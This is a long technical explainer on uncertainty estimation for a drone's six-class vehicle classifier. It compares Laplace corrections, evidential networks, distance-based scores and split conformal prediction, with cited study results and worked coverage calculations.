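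More recent tests also show modest gains. In *Activation-Space Uncertainty Quantification for Pretrained Networks*, Bergna, Depeweg and colleagues (2026) applied several corrections to a trained ResNet-44. Kronecker-factored last-layer Laplace reduced the average logarithmic penalty from 0.275 to 0.232 and raised the share of correctly ranked pairs from 88.5% to 89.4%. On two simpler image sets, where the uncorrected networks were already well calibrated, it increased the calibration gap from 0.5 to 0.9 percentage points on one and from 0.7 to 1.7 on the other.

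Running time in the ResNet-44 test rose from 0.76 to 1.97 seconds, although a version without the Kronecker form took only 0.96.

Bergna and colleagues' own method puts the uncertainty on the outputs of hidden units instead of the weights, and leaves the network's original predictions unchanged. It ranked 93.1% of pairs correctly but took 2.85 seconds. It must also store a compressed set of training activations, which Bergna and colleagues call its main limitation.

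Whether last-layer Laplace helps also depends on the number of networks on board. Jordahn and colleagues compared five variants on images, text and molecules, and ranked them from 1 (best) to 5 by the probability they gave to the correct answers. For single networks, last-layer Laplace had an average rank of 3.1 and the plain network 4.6. For ensembles of five, last-layer Laplace averaged 3.5 and the plain ensemble 2.7. Jordahn and colleagues recommend last-layer Laplace when memory is too limited for a large ensemble, as it is on the drone.

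### Why a posterior does not guarantee coverage

A posterior depends on the prior, and the training images may not show whether the prior is right. In the example of the feature that was always zero in training, raising the prior variance from 1 to 4 raises the logit's variance from 9 to 36. Confidence then falls from 87% to 74% with the same images. Developers usually tune the prior variance on held-out images, but if the feature is zero in those too, the held-out images provide no evidence about its weight.

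A posterior also assumes that the model can represent whatever the drone sees. If a bus drives past and the classifier has no class for buses, it still divides 100% of the probability among its six classes. Training on more images of those six classes narrows the posterior but doesn't add the missing class.

Bayesian software often reports a credible interval, a range that has, for example, a 90% posterior probability of containing the unknown quantity. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) explains that such intervals do not in general contain the true value in 90% of repeated experiments. They can when the model and prior are correct, as *CLT in high-dimensional Bayesian linear regression with low SNR* (2025) shows for linear regression, a simpler model than a neural network. The same paper shows that treating the weights as independent, as most variational networks do, can change how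 often the intervals contain the true value.

Ries, Michalenko and colleagues measured the gap on 100 simulated two-class data sets in a Sandia study, *Comparing the quality of neural network uncertainty estimates for classification problems*. Because the data were simulated, they knew the true probability of each class at every point and could count how often the 90% intervals contained it.

| Method | Intervals containing the true probability | Average width | Calibration error |
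|---|---|---|---|
| Markov chain Monte Carlo | 91% | 0.22 | 0.04 |
| Ensemble trained on resampled data | 84% | 0.25 | 0.04 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 67% | 0.15 | 0.04 |
| Variational network | 59% | 0.38 | 0.08 |
| Deep ensemble | 48% | 0.09 | 0.04 |

The variational intervals were the widest and still missed the true probability 41% of the time. The deep ensemble had the same calibration error as Markov chain Monte Carlo but about half its coverage, so low calibration error does not show that the intervals are reliable. These networks had only two layers of ten units, and the researchers say other variational software might do better. Testers cannot check coverage this way on real photographs because nobody knows the true class probabilities.

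The choice of approximation can also change an analyst's workload. Ries and colleagues applied the same methods to a simulated aerial scene with hidden targets, where software set aside pixels whose interval lay entirely above 80% or below 20%. It set aside 81% of the pixels with Markov chain Monte Carlo and 27% with the variational network. Of more than 1.5 million test pixels, about 285,000 remained uncertain with Markov chain Monte Carlo and 1.1 million with the variational network.

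*Uncertainty Quantification for Quantum Fidelity Estimation* (2026) compares Bayesian and conformal intervals on a physics problem. With the correct prior, the Bayesian intervals reached their 90% coverage target and were shorter than the conformal ones. As the prior moved away from the truth, the Bayesian intervals' coverage fell further below 90%, while the conformal intervals' coverage stayed at or slightly above the target. The conformal method had the advantage of examples from the actual process. A drone's developer can get such examples only by collecting labelled images under the conditions of use.

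## Evidential networks and other scores from a single pass

Ensembles and most Bayesian networks estimate uncertainty by comparing several predictions for the same image. An evidential network makes one prediction and also outputs a number meant to indicate how much evidence supports it.

### Evidence, probabilities and the uncertainty mass

Sensoy, Kaplan and Kandemir (2018), in *Evidential Deep Learning to Quantify Classification Uncertainty*, replaced the softmax step with a function such as ReLU, so that the network outputs a non-negative number e_k for each class k. They call this number evidence. Adding one to each value gives the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution, a distribution over possible sets of class probabilities:

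α_k = e_k + 1 and S = α₁ + … + α_K

The larger S is, the more tightly the distribution clusters around its average. The network reports two things:

expected probability of class k = α_k / S

uncertainty mass u = K / S

Three possible outputs for the drone's six classes show how these behave. Entropy is in nats, as for ensembles.

| Evidence | S | Expected probabilities | Uncertainty mass | Entropy |
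|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 16.7% for every class | 1 | 1.79 |
| 24 units for military truck | 30 | 83.3% for military truck, 3.3% for each other class | 0.2 | 0.72 |
| 12 units each for military and civilian truck | 30 | 43.3% for each truck, 3.3% for each other class | 0.2 | 1.18 |

The uncertainty mass u depends only on the total evidence, so it is 0.2 whether all the evidence supports one class or is split between two. A rule that abstains only when u exceeds 0.3 would label the vehicle in both cases. The uncertainty mass is also not the probability of an error. According to the network's own probabilities, the best label is wrong 17% of the time when all the evidence supports one class and 57% of the time when it is split.

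The value of u also depends on W, the strength of the prior, which is set by convention. Liu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Evidential Deep Learning*, write the parameters as α_k = e_k + W·a_k, where a_k is a base rate for the class, and define u as W/S. The original method sets W to the number of classes. Some later versions use W = 2, which gives u = 2/26, or 0.08, for the same 24 units of evidence. Developers can also set the base rates to the class frequencies in the training data. If 2% of the training vehicles are ambulances, an image that yields no evidence gets a 2% probability of showing an ambulance, compared with 17% under equal base rates.

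### The training loss

For each training image, Sensoy and colleagues minimise

Σ [(y_k − p_k)² + p_k(1 − p_k)/(S + 1)] + λ KL(Dir(α̃), Dir(1, …, 1))

where y_k is 1 for the true class and 0 for the others, and p_k is the expected probability. The sum adds the squared error to the variance of the Dirichlet distribution. The last term penalises misplaced evidence. In α̃ the true class's parameter is reset to 1, so only evidence for wrong classes counts, and the KL divergence measures how far that evidence moves the distribution from total ignorance. The weight λ rises from 0 to 1 over the first ten passes through the data. Without this delay, the penalty could drive the evidence to zero before the network had learned much.

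These are the costs at λ = 1 when the image shows a military truck:

| Output | Squared error and variance | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 24 units for military truck | 0.04 | 0 |
| No evidence | 0.95 | 0 |
| 12 units for each truck | 0.53 | 4.69 |
| 24 units for civilian truck | 1.64 | 7.23 |

As intended, the penalty makes the loss for a confident error much higher than the loss for an output with no evidence. But it also affects ambiguous images. Suppose haze makes the two trucks indistinguishable, and each is the right answer half the time. Assigning 12 units of evidence to each truck gives a loss of 5.22 per image, compared with 0.95 for assigning none. Training therefore pushes the evidence for such images towards zero, and a familiar truck in haze can end up with nearly the same uncertainty mass as an unknown vehicle.

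### The Army's interest and the first results

Kaplan works at the US Army Research Laboratory, which funded the research together with the UK Ministry of Defence. Mobility Engineering Technology's *AI Research Strengthens Certainty in Battlefield Decision-Making* describes the laboratory's wider work on combining sensor data when computing power is scarce and enemies disrupt communications. Evidential networks, which the article does not mention, fit those conditions because they need only one forward pass and a sensor can send the network's whole output over a weak link as six numbers.

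Another computer can then combine those numbers using subjective logic, a calculus for opinions with explicit uncertainty. An opinion consists of a belief for each class, e_k/S, and the uncertainty mass, and these add up to one. Each opinion corresponds to exactly one Dirichlet distribution. *Trusted Multi-View Classification with Dynamic Evidential Fusion* (2022) uses this correspondence to merge the outputs of networks that receive different views of the same object.

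One fusion rule for independent sources adds their evidence. If a camera and a radar each give 24 units to military truck, the total is 48, the expected probability rises from 83% to 91%, and u falls from 0.2 to 0.11. A sensor with no evidence leaves the result unchanged, which is useful when smoke blocks the camera's view. But u also falls to 0.11 if the camera gives 24 units to military truck and the radar gives 24 to civilian truck, so the software has to check for conflict separately.

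Sensoy and colleagues tested the method on small images. On handwritten digits, the evidential network was 99.3% accurate and an ordinary network 99.4%. On five classes of CIFAR-10 photographs, the evidential network was 83% accurate, the ordinary network 76%, Monte Carlo dropout 84% and a deep ensemble 79%. When they gradually rotated a digit 1, the ordinary network labelled it 2 and then 5 with high confidence, while the evidential network's uncertainty rose sharply once the rotation reached about 50 degrees.

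They also tested the networks trained on digits with letters, and the networks trained on photographs with the other five CIFAR-10 classes. The evidential network's probabilities came closest to maximum entropy in both tests. On images altered by a one-step attack, the evidential network was less accurate than dropout but much less confident when wrong. The attack aimed only to change the label, so the result does not cover an enemy who also tries to raise the network's evidence.

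To treat all methods alike, these comparisons used the entropy of the expected probabilities. They are therefore evidence for the training method as a whole, but provide little evidence about the uncertainty mass u. The paper's support for u is a curve showing that accuracy rises as the network rejects images with high u.

### Why the size of u is arbitrary

The criticism in *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation* (Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2022) starts from the fact that labels are samples from the class probabilities, so a network can learn those probabilities from them. Learning a distribution over probabilities in the same way would require samples of the probabilities themselves, which don't exist because the true probabilities for a given image are fixed.

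Without the penalty, multiplying every α by ten always lowers the loss, because it leaves the expected probabilities unchanged but increases S, which shrinks the variance term p_k(1 − p_k)/(S + 1). For a coin that lands heads in six of ten tosses, the best output is therefore complete certainty that the probability of heads is 60%.

The penalty prevents this, but its weight determines how much uncertainty remains. Bengs and colleagues simulated a fair coin and computed the loss-minimising distribution over its probability of heads. The table shows the entropy of that distribution, on a scale from 0 (complete certainty) to 9.97 (complete ignorance).

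| Tosses | λ = 0 | λ = 0.1 | λ = 1 | λ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 7.38 | 9.62 | 9.96 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 4.87 | 6.43 | 8.19 |
| 100,000 | 0 | 1.58 | 3.22 | 4.87 |

A thousand tosses with λ = 0.1 leave the same uncertainty as 100,000 tosses with λ = 10, so one cannot tell from the entropy alone how much data lies behind it. The table is weaker support for the further criticism that evidential uncertainty need not shrink as data accumulate, because here it does shrink. The figures look as if the penalty was applied once to the whole series of tosses. Evidential training applies the penalty to every example, so adding examples does not dilute it.

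Shen, Ryu and colleagues (2024), in *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?*, make that charge more precisely. They found an error in the proofs by Bengs and colleagues, which set the entropy of a fully certain distribution to zero when it is minus infinity, but they reached a similar conclusion by another route. For several common evidential losses, training pulls the parameters towards

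α_k = 1 + (true probability of class k) / λ

This formula does not include the number of training images. For the drone's six classes, λ = 0.1 gives S = 16 and u = 0.38, and λ = 0.01 gives S = 106 and u = 0.06, whether the developer has a thousand images or a million. In their experiments, accuracy improved with more training data, but the reported epistemic uncertainty hardly changed.

The formula assumes a logarithmic loss and a penalty on all evidence. With squared error, the target is also fixed but has no simple formula. Sensoy and colleagues' penalty does not apply to evidence for the true class, so their loss sets no upper limit on the evidence for images whose label is never in doubt.

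A simulation can supply a reference for epistemic uncertainty, even if nobody can observe the right amount in the field. In *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?*, Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues (2024) trained an ordinary network on each of 100 freshly drawn data sets and used the spread of the predictions as the reference. The evidential networks' spread differed substantially from it, especially where there were no training data, and no value of λ they tried closed the gap. They describe the penalty as an "uncertainty budget" because λ fixes the total uncertainty over the training examples and the network only distributes it. That would explain why u can rank images usefully even though its size is arbitrary.

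Fusing sensors by adding their evidence requires the evidence to be on the same scale, which a correct ranking of inputs doesn't guarantee. Suppose the camera's developer chose λ = 0.01 and the radar's chose λ = 0.1. Under the formula from Shen and colleagues, the camera assigns about 100 units of evidence to a clear case and the radar about 10. If the camera favours military truck and the radar civilian truck, the fused probability of a military truck is 87%, even if the radar is the more accurate sensor. Developers should therefore rescale each sensor's evidence on labelled data before fusing the outputs.

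### Replies from defenders

Liu and colleagues accept that u does not vanish with unlimited data. They argue that because an evidential network, unlike a Bayesian network, treats its weights as known, u describes only the remaining uncertainty about the class probabilities, which they call distributional uncertainty. They show that for large S, the disagreement term used for ensembles is approximately (K − 1)/(2S), which is proportional to u. This gives u a clearer meaning, but S still depends on the developer's settings.

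*Variational Inference for Evidential Deep Learning* (2026) repairs parts of the method. It derives the added one in α_k = e_k + 1, previously a rule of thumb, and applies the penalty to every class, which limits evidence for the true class too. *An Epistemic Position-Based Click Model* (2026), a study of search results, uses evidential learning only as a heuristic that can give a reasonable proxy for uncertainty.

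Shen and colleagues suggest obtaining the missing information from several networks, each trained on a different random subset of the data. The developer then trains one evidential network to reproduce the spread of their predictions. In the researchers' tests, this was among the best evidential methods for both detecting unfamiliar images and ranking errors. The extra computation happens during training, so the drone still needs only one pass.

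One could argue that evidential scores work well in practice, whatever they mean. Hayta, Laus and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Plug-in Losses for Evidential Deep Learning* with a small network that recognises 30 spoken words. They withheld the most uncertain answers until 99.9% of the rest were right, then measured the share of all recordings that the network still answered correctly.

| Network | Ranked by entropy | Ranked by uncertainty mass |
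|---|---|---|
| Ordinary softmax | 88.4% | 62.0% |
| Softmax with the evidential penalty | 84.5% | 80.4% |
| Evidential, squared error, with penalty | 80.9% | 80.9% |
| Evidential, logarithmic loss, with penalty | 81.6% | 81.6% |
| Evidential, logarithmic loss, no penalty | 75.6% | 47.1% |

The ordinary network with entropy did best, although results varied by several points between training runs. All the recordings contained familiar words, so the test does not cover unfamiliar inputs.

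The penalty greatly improved the ranking by uncertainty mass in the networks tested both with and without it. But it was not essential, since two evidential networks trained on a simplified loss that depends only on the expected probabilities reached 83.6% and 82.5% without it. Shen and colleagues found that a weaker penalty worked better for detecting unfamiliar images. On CIFAR-10, performance improved as they reduced λ from 0.1 to 0.0001. The two studies used different data and slightly different penalties, but a developer should not assume that one value of λ will suit both tasks.

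### Distance from the training data

Distance-aware methods measure how far a new image lies from the training images, usually in terms of the features that enter the last layer. The simplest version fits a bell-shaped distribution to each class's features and computes

d² = (φ − μ_k)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (φ − μ_k)

where φ holds the new image's features, μ_k is the average for class k and Σ the covariance. The smallest such value over the six classes, called the Mahalanobis distance after taking the square root, is the warning score. With 512 features, the averages and one shared matrix take about 1 MB, and the network needs no retraining.

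This fails if the network maps an unfamiliar vehicle to the same features as a familiar one. A network trained only to separate six classes need not preserve the details that distinguish a fire engine from a military truck. The spectral-normalised neural Gaussian process (SNGP) addresses this during training by limiting how much each layer can distort distances between inputs. Its last layer approximates a Gaussian process, a model whose variance grows as inputs move away from the training data. With 1,024 features in that layer, the covariance matrix takes about 4 MB, which fits in the drone's memory.

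*Don't Collapse Your Features* (2026) supports the concern about lost detail. It reports that center loss, a training term that pulls each class's features together, makes unfamiliar inputs harder to detect, and that a multi-scale Mahalanobis score does best.

Some evidential networks make the evidence proportional to the density of training features near the new image, so in principle the evidence disappears far from the training data. Shen and colleagues found that these networks had no clear advantage over ordinary evidential networks on real images. They also report that the density models can perform poorly even with a moderate number of features.

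Distance also doesn't show when an input resembles more than one known class. A truck in haze may lie close to many training images of both truck types, so the software needs entropy as well. An input far from the training data is also not necessarily hard to classify. On simulated two-class data, Hoarau (2026) found in *Can we trust our models?* that a score based on distance from the class centres was high in all four corners of the plot, although the actual error was not.

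The unfamiliar images in Shen and colleagues' tests were house numbers, clothing, web photographs and corrupted copies of familiar pictures. A new type of truck is probably harder to detect than these if the classifier already knows other trucks. In the *Torch-Uncertainty* benchmark on ImageNet, every method found unknown classes harder to detect when they were similar to known ones. The drone's developer should therefore test with vehicles that resemble the six classes but don't belong to them, such as fire engines and buses.

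### Testing the ranking

A tester can check how well any of these scores ranks errors, for example by testing the claim that a wrongly labelled vehicle gets a higher score than a correctly labelled one in at least 85% of random pairs. The number of errors limits the precision of the result. With 80 wrong labels and 920 right ones, a measured 85% has a standard error of about 3 percentage points, assuming independent encounters. The tester should also run the test on an ordinary softmax network, since its entropy may rank errors just as well. Detection of unfamiliar vehicles needs a separate test with its own images.

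The calibration tests used for softmax scores also work on the expected probabilities α_k/S, but not on the uncertainty mass u, because u = 0.2 does not mean that any countable event is expected to happen 20% of the time.

Hoarau proposes a test for distributions over probabilities, so far only for two classes. It groups inputs with similar outputs and compares the reported variance with the average squared gap between the sampled probabilities and the observed frequency. But that average always equals the variance plus (frequency − mean)², so a distribution passes whenever its mean equals the observed frequency, whatever its variance. Multiplying every Dirichlet parameter by ten would cut the variance to about a tenth without changing the test result.

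The requirement should therefore fix λ, W and the base rates along with the network's weights. If the developer retrains with different settings, an abstention threshold of u = 0.3 may reject a very different share of images, and someone has to reset it on labelled data. A conformal threshold can use any of these scores because it depends only on their order.

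## Setting a threshold with conformal prediction

Softmax scores, ensemble averages and evidential outputs can all rank the labels for an image, but none of them limits how often the drone is wrong. Split conformal prediction turns any of these rankings into prediction sets with guaranteed marginal coverage. It is called "split" because the developer calibrates on different images from those used in training.

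### The four steps

Suppose the drone's developer has 500 calibration images and wants 95% coverage, so α = 0.05.

1. Choose a nonconformity score. The simplest is one minus the softmax score: s(x, y) = 1 − p(y | x).
2. Run the final network on all 500 images and record the score of each true label. If the network gives an ambulance a 30% score for "ambulance", the recorded value is 0.70.
3. Sort the 500 values and take the one at rank k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. Here 501 × 0.95 = 475.95, so the threshold q is the 476th smallest score.
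4. For each new image, list every label whose score is at most q.

If the 476th smallest score is 0.93, the drone lists every label with a softmax score of at least 7%. The truck image from the first example scored 76% for military truck, 17% for civilian truck and 4% for ambulance, so the drone lists "military truck or civilian truck".

The rank is easy to get slightly wrong. *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems* (2026) describes the threshold as the plain 1 − α quantile, which would be the 475th score and give average coverage of 94.8%. This error matters more with fewer images. With 40, the plain quantile is the 38th score and gives average coverage of 92.7%, while the correct rank, 39, gives 95.1%.

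### Why the 476th score gives 95% coverage

Add the score of the new image's true label to the 500 calibration scores. Nobody knows this score yet, but if the 501 images are exchangeable and the developer fixed the network beforehand, the 501 scores are exchangeable too. If no two scores tie, the new one is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 501. The prediction set contains the true label exactly when that rank is 476 or lower, so

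P(true label is in the set) = 476/501 ≈ 95.01%.

The proof does not require the network to be accurate or well calibrated. If no scores are tied, average coverage is between 1 − α and 1 − α + 1/(n + 1), which is 95% to 95.2% here.

Ties can only raise coverage, and they are likely if the drone's network outputs its scores as 8-bit numbers, which have 256 possible values. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that, with ties, coverage exceeds 95% by at most the average share of images tied at the threshold. If 3% of images tie there, coverage could be as high as 98%, with larger sets than necessary. Randomising the scores brings coverage closer to the target, but the same image can then get different sets on different runs, which makes testing harder.

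A developer can invalidate the proof even if the data do not change. Calibrating on training images does this because the network has already fitted them, which makes their scores, and therefore the threshold, too low. Using the 500 calibration images to choose the best of several networks or score functions also does this, because the choice then depends on those images but not on the new one. The developer could instead use 100 of the images to choose and set the threshold at the 381st smallest score among the other 400.

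### The coverage of one fielded drone

As with the 90% target earlier, the guarantee is an average over possible calibration sets, and one drone's coverage may be higher or lower. For independent images without ties, the 95% target gives a Beta(476, 25) distribution, with a mean of 95.0% and a standard deviation of

√(476 × 25 / (501² × 502)) ≈ 0.97 percentage points.

About 47% of calibrations give a drone coverage below 95%, and about 3% give it coverage below 93%. These percentages are the same for every network and score because a threshold's coverage, the share of all vehicles that score at or below it, has the same distribution as the 476th smallest of 500 random numbers between 0 and 1.

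If 100 drones each had a threshold set from their own 500 calibration images, their coverage would average about 95%, with some above and some below. If all 100 carry the same software and threshold, they have the same coverage under the same conditions, so a calibration set that happens to give low coverage affects the whole fleet.

A buyer who wants assurance about the particular system it is buying can ask for a higher rank. With the 484th smallest score as the threshold, fewer than 5% of calibrations end up below 95% coverage. Average coverage rises to 96.6%, so the prediction sets become somewhat larger. Using 2,000 calibration images would also help, by cutting the standard deviation of coverage to about half a point. Both calculations assume that the images are drawn independently, because exchangeability alone does not limit how far one system's coverage can be from the average.

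### Choosing a score

Every score gives the same marginal guarantee, but the choice of score affects how large the sets are and which images get the large ones. Rescaling a score without changing its order does not change the sets.

The plain softmax score, which some papers call LAC or HPS, tends to give small prediction sets. If the network's probabilities were exactly right, no other score would give a smaller average set size at the same marginal coverage. The sets are small partly because they leave out plausible labels on hard images, where each extra label adds little coverage. Suppose the set includes every label that scores at least 20%, and the labels for an image score 40%, 18%, 15%, 12%, 10% and 5%. The drone lists only the first label, even though that label has just a 40% chance of being right according to the network's own scores.

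Adaptive prediction sets (APS) avoid this. In the version that Angelopoulos and colleagues describe, a label's score is the total probability of all labels ranked above it. The six labels of the hard image score 0, 0.40, 0.58, 0.73, 0.85 and 0.95, so a threshold of 0.90 includes five of them. If the probabilities are correct, APS gives the smallest sets that reach a chosen coverage for every image, apart from technical exceptions. Real networks only approximate those probabilities, so these results can guide design but do not provide further guarantees.

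APS has its own weakness. *Spatial-Aware Conformal Prediction for Trustworthy Hyperspectral Image Classification* (2024) explains that softmax gives many unlikely classes a little probability each, and APS tends to let these classes into the sets. Regularised APS (RAPS) adds a penalty for low-ranked labels. For the truck image, a penalty of 0.1 for each rank beyond the second has this effect:

| Label | Softmax | Plain score | APS | RAPS |
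|---|---|---|---|---|
| Military truck | 76% | 0.24 | 0 | 0 |
| Civilian truck | 17% | 0.83 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Ambulance | 4% | 0.96 | 0.93 | 1.03 |

Each column needs its own threshold, computed from the calibration images. Another variant, sorted APS (SAPS), keeps the highest softmax score and uses only the ranks of the other labels.

RAPS helps most when there are many classes, so a drone classifier with six may gain little from it. *Aerial Image Classification in Scarce and Unconstrained Environments via Conformal Prediction* (2025) is closer to the drone's case, with seven classes and three common networks. At a 90% target, all three conformal methods it compares reached 90% median coverage. Sets built with the plain softmax score averaged at most about two labels.

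The same four steps work with the other methods. The developer replaces p(y | x) with the averaged probability for an ensemble or Monte Carlo dropout, the corrected probability for a Laplace correction, or α_k/S for an evidential network. The drone must compute the score in the field exactly as the developer did in calibration, so a threshold calibrated with 20 dropout passes is not valid for a drone that runs three.

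The evidential uncertainty mass u can't serve as the score by itself because it is the same for every label of an image, so the drone would list either all six classes or none. However, we can use it to adjust another score so that the sets are larger for doubtful images.

### Adjusting scores by energy

Akhavan Attar, Asadollahzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Softmax Is Not Enough (for Adaptive Conformal Classification)*, make such an adjustment using the logits. They start from the fact that softmax discards information. Subtracting 3 from every logit of the truck image leaves all six softmax scores unchanged, even though the network now responds more weakly to every class. The negative free energy retains this information:

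−F(x) = ln(exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K))

The value of −F is 4.27 for the original truck image and 1.27 for the weaker one. The method multiplies each score by ln(1 + exp(−F)), which is 4.29 for the first image and 1.52 for the second. This is equivalent to giving each image its own threshold. If calibration on the multiplied scores gives q = 3.9, the effective APS threshold for the first image is 3.9/4.29 = 0.91, and its prediction set contains the two truck labels. The threshold for the second image is 3.9/1.52 = 2.56, and its set contains all six labels.

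The table shows average set sizes for a ResNet-56 network on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes. Every version reached its target coverage to within rounding.

| Score | 90% target | 95% target | 99% target |
|---|---|---|---|
| APS | 3.17 | 6.91 | 25.79 |
| APS with energy | 3.16 | 6.49 | 22.90 |
| RAPS | 3.13 | 8.17 | 30.88 |
| RAPS with energy | 3.13 | 6.18 | 23.63 |
| SAPS | 2.87 | 7.47 | 29.80 |
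| SAPS with energy | 2.87 | 5.94 | 22.90 |

The adjustment made almost no difference at the 90% target but shrank the sets by 6% to 24% at 95%. Raising the target from 90% to 99% had a much larger effect, making the sets seven to ten times as large. RAPS, despite its penalty, gave larger sets than APS at the two higher targets.

Theory supports energy less strongly than these results do. Akhavan Attar and colleagues prove that energy measures how unlikely an image is according to a density implied by the network. But adding a constant to all of an image's logits changes that density without changing the training loss, so ordinary training does not force the density to match the real frequency of images. A developer should therefore compare the energy adjustment with other scores on held-out images. Computing the adjustment needs no extra forward pass.

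### Better networks give smaller sets

Because the rank fixes average coverage, improving the network lowers the threshold and removes labels from the prediction sets. Ruijs, Kosiakova and Javed (2026) give an example in *Beyond Accuracy* using Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small greyscale pictures of clothing in ten classes. They calibrated two networks on 2,000 images with the plain softmax score and tested them on 8,000.

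| | H-CNN VGG16 | GoogLeNet |
|---|---|---|
| Best accuracy | 93.0% | 89.7% |
| Gap between confidence and accuracy | 5.7 points | 2.8 points |
| Coverage at a 95% target | 95% | 95% |
| Sets with one label | 7,551 | 6,431 |
| Sets with two labels | 398 | 1,377 |
| Sets with three or four labels | 51 | 192 |

The sets averaged 1.06 labels for the first network and 1.22 for the second, GoogLeNet. The more accurate network was more overconfident, but calibration corrected for that on average. Ruijs and colleagues see GoogLeNet's larger sets as a sign that it indicates uncertainty more reliably. But at equal coverage, larger sets are less informative, and a buyer would need to know whether the extra labels appeared on the images that GoogLeNet misclassified.

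They also ran both networks with 50 dropout passes per image. This halved GoogLeNet's calibration gap to 1.4 points but left the other network's almost unchanged. Both networks lost a little accuracy. On the drone, 50 passes would take 300 ms.

The drone does not know the true label of a new image, so conformal prediction can't enlarge the set when the network gives that label a low score, although the paper suggests that it does. If the network gives 99% to the wrong class, the set from the plain score will usually contain only that class.

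Uncertainty methods without a conformal step can fall far short of a coverage target. *Conformal Prediction for Neural Operators* (2026) tested networks that predict physical quantities, with a 90% target. Intervals from Monte Carlo dropout covered between 18% and 43% of the true values, depending on the dropout rate, and ensembles of two to seven networks covered 52% to 72%. Conformal intervals covered 91% to 92%. The percentages do not carry over to class labels, but the comparison illustrates why the spread between predictions needs calibration before anyone uses it to claim coverage.

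A developer can compare methods fairly by using the same coverage target for each and measuring the average size of the prediction sets, as *JUCAL* does at 99% and 99.9%. An ensemble of three is worth its extra 12 ms only if its sets are usefully smaller than those of one network.

### Coverage for ambulances

With the threshold at the 476th score, 24 of the 500 calibration images have higher scores. If ten of the images (2%) show ambulances, all ten could be among those 24. The drone would then miss most ambulances while its marginal coverage stayed at 95%.

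Uneven training data make this more likely. Akhavan Attar and colleagues note that networks are less confident about classes with few training images, so a single softmax threshold tends to cover those classes too rarely. Similar-looking classes cause the same problem. In the test by Ruijs and colleagues, GoogLeNet labelled only 670 of 1,000 shirts correctly, and the 95% coverage is an average over all ten kinds of clothing.

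A tester will find this failure only by counting misses for each class separately.

Per-class calibration fixes this. The developer sorts each class's scores separately and sets six thresholds, one per class. The drone then lists "ambulance" if that label's score is within the ambulance threshold. If the network often gives real ambulances low softmax scores, that threshold might be 0.98, so the drone would list "ambulance" whenever its softmax score was at least 2%. The truck image would then get three labels instead of two.

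The required rank for a class with n images is (n + 1) × 0.95, rounded up. With 18 images or fewer, the required rank is higher than n, so no score has that rank. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) sets the threshold to infinity in this case, so the drone has to list the class every time.

| Images of the class | Rank of the threshold | Average coverage | Standard deviation |
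|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | None; always list the class | 100% | 0 |
| 19 | 19th | 95.0% | 4.8 points |
| 40 | 39th | 95.1% | 3.3 points |
| 83 | 80th | 95.2% | 2.3 points |

If the developer has 15 ambulance images, every prediction set includes "ambulance". This protects ambulances, but the drone can never report "military truck" alone, so a rule that requires a single label would make it abstain on every truck. In test data, ambulance coverage is perfect and no other class appears alone in a set.

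Photographing four more ambulances would bring the total to 19, the minimum for a 95% coverage target. Nineteen images are still a weak basis, because there is a 13.5% chance (0.9¹⁹) that the resulting ambulance coverage is below 90%. The developer could also accept a 90% target for ambulances, which needs only nine images, or combine ambulances and civilian trucks into one group of civilian vehicles. The combined group would get 95% coverage, but ambulances within it may not.

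### Coverage for other groups and single images

The same method works for any groups the developer defines in advance, such as vehicles at short, medium and long range. Angelopoulos and colleagues call the general form Mondrian conformal prediction. The number of images per group falls quickly as the number of groups grows. Six classes at three ranges make 18 groups, with an average of 28 images each.

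An operator would like 95% coverage for the particular image on the screen, but no method can usefully guarantee this without further assumptions when images vary continuously. The developer has never seen the exact image the drone captures, and nothing in the calibration set rules out that it is an exception. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that a method with this guarantee would have to include each possible label, however implausible, at least 95% of the time.

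A higher marginal coverage target can also protect groups that nobody has defined, though the guarantee is weaker. At 99% marginal coverage, the drone's prediction sets omit the true class for 1% of vehicles. Even if all those misses fall within one group that makes up a fifth of traffic, that group still has 95% coverage. With 500 calibration images, the threshold for 99% coverage is the 496th smallest score. This higher threshold makes the sets larger for every vehicle, including those that are easy to classify.

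### Sets with one label

With 95% coverage, more than 5% of single-label sets can still be wrong. Sets with several labels are more likely to include the true one, so misses tend to concentrate in the single-label sets. The drone in the earlier case had 91% coverage, but 13% of its single labels were wrong.

Marginal coverage does give an upper limit:

error rate among single labels ≤ α / (share of sets with one label)

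If 60% of the sets have a single label, the limit is 8.3%. For the clothing networks, assuming exactly 95% coverage, it is about 5.3% for H-CNN VGG16 and 6.2% for GoogLeNet. The limit is close to 5% when nearly all sets have one label and rises well above 5% when few do. To find the actual rate, a tester calculates the fraction of single-label sets that are wrong. If that rate is too high for automatic action, the developer needs a stricter rule for acting on a label, tested on a separate set of images.

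Sets can also be empty. If the plain threshold admits only labels with a score of at least 50%, an image split 45% to 40% between two types of truck gets no label. *Interpretable Deep Learning Framework for Improved Disease Classification in Medical Imaging* (2025) uses a fallback rule that prevents empty sets. Adding a label can't reduce coverage, but it can turn an empty set into a doubtful single label. On the drone, it would be safer to treat an empty set as an abstention, and the tester should count such sets separately.

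### Vehicles outside the six classes

Bus is not one of the drone's six classes, so no prediction set can contain a bus's true label. If buses and other vehicles outside those classes make up more than 5% of traffic, coverage will be below 95% even if every prediction set includes all six classes.

Developers can easily hide this failure by removing unlisted vehicles from the calibration and test images. The measured coverage then applies only to vehicles in the six classes. Testers should therefore include buses and fire engines, count each as a miss, and record the prediction set the classifier gives for each. A large or empty set at least warns the operator, while a single label such as "military truck" may lead to an attack.

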